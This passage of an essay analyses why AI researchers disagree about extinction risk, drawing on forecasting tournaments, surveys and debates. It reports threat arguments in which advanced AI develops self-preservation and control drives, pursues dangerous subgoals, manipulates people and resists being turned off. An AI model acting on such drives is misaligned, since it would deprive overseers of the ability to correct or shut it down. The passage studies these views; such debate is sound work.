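A deadline of 2100 makes the sceptics look more optimistic about AI than they are, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. If their 30 percent were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3 percent would fall before 2100, about 19 times their estimate of 0.12 percent. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the broader list of bad outcomes and their expectation that AI will take a long time to gain that much power.

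Several sceptics considered even their own low estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high". Bengio makes much the same argument, so people with very different estimates can support similar policies.

### What people expect of new technology

The sceptics and the concerned group reached opposite forecasts from different but reasonable summaries of the past. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents.

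Bengio compares strong opinions about AI risk to machine learning models that fit the same data but disagree strongly where data are scarce. For example, two rules can fit the observed values 1, 2 and 4 perfectly. One doubles the number each time, and the other adds 1, then 2, then 3 and so on. Their next predictions, 8 and 7, are close, but ten steps after the start, the first rule gives 1,024 and the second gives 56.

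Different starting assumptions may be why a few more years of evidence would do so little to bring the groups together. People with different assumptions can agree about next year's AI models and still disagree completely about 2100. The study supports this explanation better than the others, because the participants shared a definition, a deadline and many hours of discussion, and still had different starting points. But the support is limited, because there were only 22 participants, the researchers chose them because they disagreed, and the starting points people describe may be justifications they found later.

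The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics didn't trust for forecasting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's project summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, asked whether the concerned participants reason this way about everything or only about AI, since doing it only for AI might be special pleading. The study didn't test this.

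### Who has to prove their case

Another reader suggested that the concerned group has to rely on long arguments because it expects a break with the past and must explain why one would happen. Sceptics can simply point out that nobody has ever built AI that surpasses people in general and that no technology has driven humanity extinct. A third reader agreed but didn't think this excused the group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He took the group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as strong evidence against its argument.

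The concerned group would say that the sceptics have it backwards. The first point in the group's summary of its own position was that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right. One reader noticed that this point was missing from the sceptics' summary of the concerned position, which suggests that the two sides understood each other a little less well than the researchers thought.

The choice between these descriptions can matter more than any probability in them. Suppose catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 60 percent chance given the ones before it. The risk is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. Now suppose survival requires five things to go right, each with the same 60 percent chance. The chance of survival is then about 8 percent, and the risk is about 92 percent. The two calculations use the same probabilities and differ only in whether catastrophe or survival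 is the default outcome.

The scientists can partly settle their disagreement by looking at the steps in each argument. Marcus points out that people live all over the world. An attacker would have to overcome that obstacle, so doing so belongs on the list of things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Hinton argues from subgoals that dangerous behavior is the default, which would mean that somebody must succeed in preventing it. An estimate needs to include both kinds of step, because counting only one kind gives a number that is too extreme.

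Scientists may also confuse caution in making claims with caution in taking risks. Bengio recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi over whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10 percent and thought it was conservative to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was conservative to assume it would happen and take precautions. Fermi led the team that produced the first such reaction three years later.

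Someone could accept Fermi's 10 percent and still act as Szilard did. In principle, then, the burden of proof affects what people should do but not the probability. In practice, a researcher used to claiming nothing without strong evidence may turn "nobody has shown this" into "this is very unlikely". I know of no study that measures how often this happens, but it fits the way some sceptics ask for proof when they are asked for a number.

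### Familiarity with the arguments

A simpler explanation is that many AI experts haven't encountered the case for concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. He asked how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

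Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to Hinton's idea that AI systems with different goals will adopt similar subgoals. Respondents who knew less about safety concepts tended to be less worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that surpass their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others.

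Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control, think the risks are overstated and want general AI soon. Others see future AI as an agent that may develop its own drives, and want more caution. He suggests scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Worry may also come first, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and chose the field, and they may account for part of the correlation. 51 percent of all respondents expected drives for self-preservation and control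 to emerge in advanced AI, so many people knew the idea without knowing the term.

Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly gave each person one of four short texts: a passage by Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies, a vivid forecast of rapid AI progress, or a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. A five-minute reading is a weak test, and only 87 people continued past it.

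A talk can have more effect, at least on newcomers. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone, and a physicist then questioned him. The audience was already worried before the talk. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 60 percent of the people who had previously heard only a little about the subject gave a higher probability afterward, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower probability and none gave a higher one. Soares co-wrote the paper, and people who have just listened to a speaker may want to agree with him. But the pattern suggests that a first encounter with the arguments can change a person's estimate, and that later ones have much less effect.

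Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of the low figures in surveys of the field, but it can't explain why the best-known scientists disagree. LeCun discussed subgoals with Russell and Bengio in 2019, and the sceptics in the eight-week study spent a median of 80 hours reading and debating the arguments.

### An argument face to face

Bengio and LeCun debated the question in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Bengio and Max Tegmark defended the claim that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it.

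*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67 percent of the audience supported the claim under debate at the start and 33 percent opposed it. A commenter on the same post says 92 percent said they could change their minds. Munk Debates (2023), the organizer, reports that 3 percent did, while the blog Global Nerdy gives LeCun and Mitchell's gain as 4 percent. LeCun and Mitchell won the debate with roughly a third of the audience on their side.

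Even that small gain may not be real. The voting system failed at the end, and the commenter suspects that some people never emailed their votes. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 of them for the claim. If 90 of those supporters didn't vote again and everyone else did, support would fall from 67 percent to 64 percent (580 out of 910) without anyone changing their mind.

The wording also concealed much of the disagreement because it contained no probability or time limit. Somebody who put the risk at 1 percent could vote yes because a 1 percent chance of extinction is a serious threat, and somebody who put it at 5 percent could vote no because catastrophe was unlikely. The result is therefore weak evidence of how high the audience thought the risk was.

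A newer method can compare the arguments of opponents who have never met. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and values. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and seldom about current facts.

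LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, agree about what AI can do now, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and that people will have AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that the software would be the most complex ever written and would need to run for a century or more without a single bug, with no second chance if it failed.

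The two arguments are easier to reconcile than the two probabilities. Disaster can be unlikely soon even if nobody can guarantee safety forever. A system with a constant 0.1 percent chance of fatal failure each year has a 9.5 percent chance of failing within a century and a 63 percent chance within a thousand years. LeCun could accept this and still expect engineers to keep lowering the yearly risk, so the dispute again depends on whether people can learn from failures in time.

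The method has its own weaknesses. The language models had to fill in at least one unstated premise for 76 percent of the conclusions, and guests on one podcast don't represent the field. Its main result is nevertheless similar to that of the eight-week study, which used a very different method. Values matter more for people such as Sutton, who disagree about whether succession by AI would be a catastrophe.

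### Building AI and forecasting its effects

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio know how neural networks learn, but that doesn't make them experts on how societies respond to new technology. Bengio concedes that AI researchers are used to running many controlled experiments, and that estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe requires reasoning closer to that of the social sciences.

Specialists seem to expect faster change than generalists, and whether this makes them more accurate depends on the subject. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to the results that AI went on to achieve on four tests, while superforecasters gave 9.7 percent. But specialists did worse on climate technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024,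 when specialists had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

Neither kind of expert forecast clearly better overall, and neither beat a simple program that extended current trends. The contrast between specialists and generalists therefore helps explain who gives high numbers, but doesn't show whose numbers to trust. It also doesn't explain why Hinton and LeCun disagree, since they have nearly the same expertise.

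### Interests and psychology

LeCun has often blamed the disagreement on other people's motives. On Twitter in October 2023, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. If governments respond to fear of extinction with expensive requirements, established companies can afford to comply, but smaller rivals and researchers who publish their models may be unable to. He said Bengio and Hinton were giving ammunition to people lobbying against open research. He has also blamed effective altruists for promoting fear of extinction.

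The research itself shows some evidence of effective altruist influence. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to the movement, funded the eight-week study and helped choose the concerned participants. This is a reason not to treat those participants as typical AI experts. It doesn't show that they are wrong, and the study's results don't obviously make them look good.

A desire for regulatory capture could lead a chief executive to exaggerate the danger. But it is a poor explanation for the warnings of Hinton, who left Google when he began to warn the public, or Bengio, who runs a nonprofit and teaches at a university. A warning may also be true even if a company profits from it.

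The opposite charge is that people play down the danger because they earn their living from AI. When LeCun worked for Meta, the company released its models openly and stood to lose from rules against doing so. But his views didn't change when he left, and survey evidence that working in industry generally has this effect is weak. In Field's survey, industry professionals agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale. The survey included fewer than 20 people from industry, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. The industry professionals were also less inclined than academics to say that safety work wastes time.

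Safety researchers averaged only 1.57 when asked whether the risks are overstated, but they too have interests that could bias their judgment. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, which makes their view tempting to believe. He thought superforecasters had much less to lose by changing their minds.

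Bengio's explanation is psychological. He says researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, and find it painful to think that their work could contribute to something terrible. He expects them to push the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments, as he says he did. He also says confirmation bias and self-serving bias can affect both sides, including him, and asks people with strong positions to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

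His own case is good evidence that guilt about building AI can keep someone's estimate low, but guilt probably isn't the main cause of low estimates. If it were, people who don't build AI should be more worried, yet the superforecasters, most of whom have no career in AI to defend, gave some of the lowest numbers.

There is also evidence of bias among people who worry about AI risk. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side in the 2022 tournament changed the other's views much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. The researchers suggest that people feel freer to seek confirmation of their beliefs when their forecasts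 won't be tested soon. That is plausible, but someone who sincerely expects danger to arrive with superintelligence would also make moderate forecasts for next year and extreme ones for 2100.

Opponents in other sciences seem to persuade each other somewhat more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had worked with their critics whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Those researchers could usually run an experiment together, which nobody can do for extinction.

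Without such experiments, people may rely on one another. In the eight-week study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect their peers to change their minds only for good reasons, though conformity could also explain it.

Scientists' estimates can differ widely because they give different weight to their peers' views. Hinton lowered his figure from above 50 percent to between 10 and 20 percent because others disagreed with him. LeCun doesn't seem to have made a similar adjustment upward, although Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, both became alarmed in 2023. If he started from zero and gave Bengio's 20 percent a weight of one-twentieth, he would arrive at 1 percent, a hundred times the figure that lists attribute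 to him.
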